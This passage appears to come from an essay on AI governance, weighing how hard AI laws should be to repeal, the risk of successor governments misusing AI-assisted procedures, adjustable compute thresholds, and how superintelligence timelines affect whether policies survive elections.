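The same protections would help opponents of regulation. A statute that preempted state AI laws without creating a federal regulator would be as hard to repeal as one that created a strong regulator, and developers would spend heavily to defend it. The case for making AI laws difficult to change therefore depends partly on who is likely to write the first one.

There is also a democratic objection to making AI limits hard to remove. Elections are supposed to let people change course, and a president who openly campaigned against the limits and won would have a fair claim to remove them. I think the best reply is that some mistakes can't be reversed. Congress can lift a limit on AI, but no later election could undo the creation of a superintelligence that humans couldn't control. This justifies making some limits slow to remove, though not permanent, and does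 little to justify entrenching ordinary rules, such as those on AI in hiring.

A later government could also misuse the system it inherits. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this danger for governments that use AI in their own administration. One government sets up AI-assisted procedures, with standard tests and records so that others can review each decision. Its successor, which may be autocratic, inherits them. At first, better records discourage abuse by exposing open violations. But once open violations become too risky, further standardization can increase the danger, because officials can learn what passes review and revise an abusive decision until it passes. Later democratic governments may also find these procedures hard to remove.

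An agency that licensed AI models might have a similar weakness, though Peterson's model doesn't cover the regulation of frontier developers. Officials who wanted to punish a developer for criticizing the president could search a long list of criteria for a reason to delay its next model. The same criteria would help the developer challenge the decision in court, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

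Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they reply that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and international control as safeguards. Peterson's results give reason to doubt that transparency would be enough. Narrow powers look more promising, since officials who can only delay a model for 60 days can do less harm to a political enemy than officials who can ban it.

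### Fixed procedures and adjustable thresholds

Congress can reduce the risk of entrenching a bad rule by fixing the procedure in law and leaving the numbers adjustable. Under the UK Act, a minister can generally change the 2050 percentage only if there have been significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy. In MIRI's draft treaty, a technical body can revise thresholds and definitions unless the executive council vetoes the change, but changes to the treaty's basic purposes need the council's consensus. The council must also hold a review conference every three years.

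A hostile official can use an adjustable threshold to weaken a policy, so it makes sense to have different rules for tightening and loosening. Congress could let an agency tighten a threshold immediately but require the agency to publish its reasons, get outside advice and wait 90 days before loosening it.

Congress could also make the threshold fall automatically, so that it would keep falling even if a president neglected the policy and left the agency without a leader. If it started at 10²⁶ operations and fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years. But if methods improved more slowly than expected, the rule would start to cover many harmless models, and a neglected agency wouldn't correct it.

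Adjustable limits can satisfy critics who accept a plan's goal but dislike a particular limit, though they do much less for people who reject the goal. The Conservative Party's *Candidates Covenant*, for example, calls it "insufficient" to change Britain's individual carbon budgets while keeping the net zero target.

### If superintelligence arrives soon

Durability may matter less if superintelligence is close. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Scher and colleagues cite expert forecasts of when AI will be able to automate AI research, with medians ranging from 2028 to 2033. If the decisive period ends by 2033, a policy adopted now has to survive one or two presidential elections instead of five.

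A plan's chances can depend heavily on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose a contested order signed in 2027 has a 40% chance of surviving one presidential election and a 16% chance of surviving two. If someone sees a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives before January 2029, a 40% chance that it arrives in the four years after that, and a 30% chance that it arrives later, the chance that the order is still in force when it arrives is at most 0.3 + (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.16), or about 51%. For someone who puts those three chances at 5%, 15% and 80%, it is at most 24%.

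This reasoning works for policies meant to be in place when superintelligence arrives, such as testing and security rules, but not for a halt, which is meant to delay that arrival. If a halt succeeds, superintelligence doesn't appear in 2030, and the halt has to survive the elections of 2032, 2036 and perhaps many more. Forecasts of early arrival mostly describe what happens without a halt, so they can't show that a short halt would be enough. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer to prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early.

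Short timelines also make a brief lapse more dangerous. If AI were automating AI research by 2029, developers might make several years' worth of progress at today's pace in a few months. If a new president then suspended testing for six months while his staff reviewed the policy, the most important models could go untested, even if he later decided to keep the tests.
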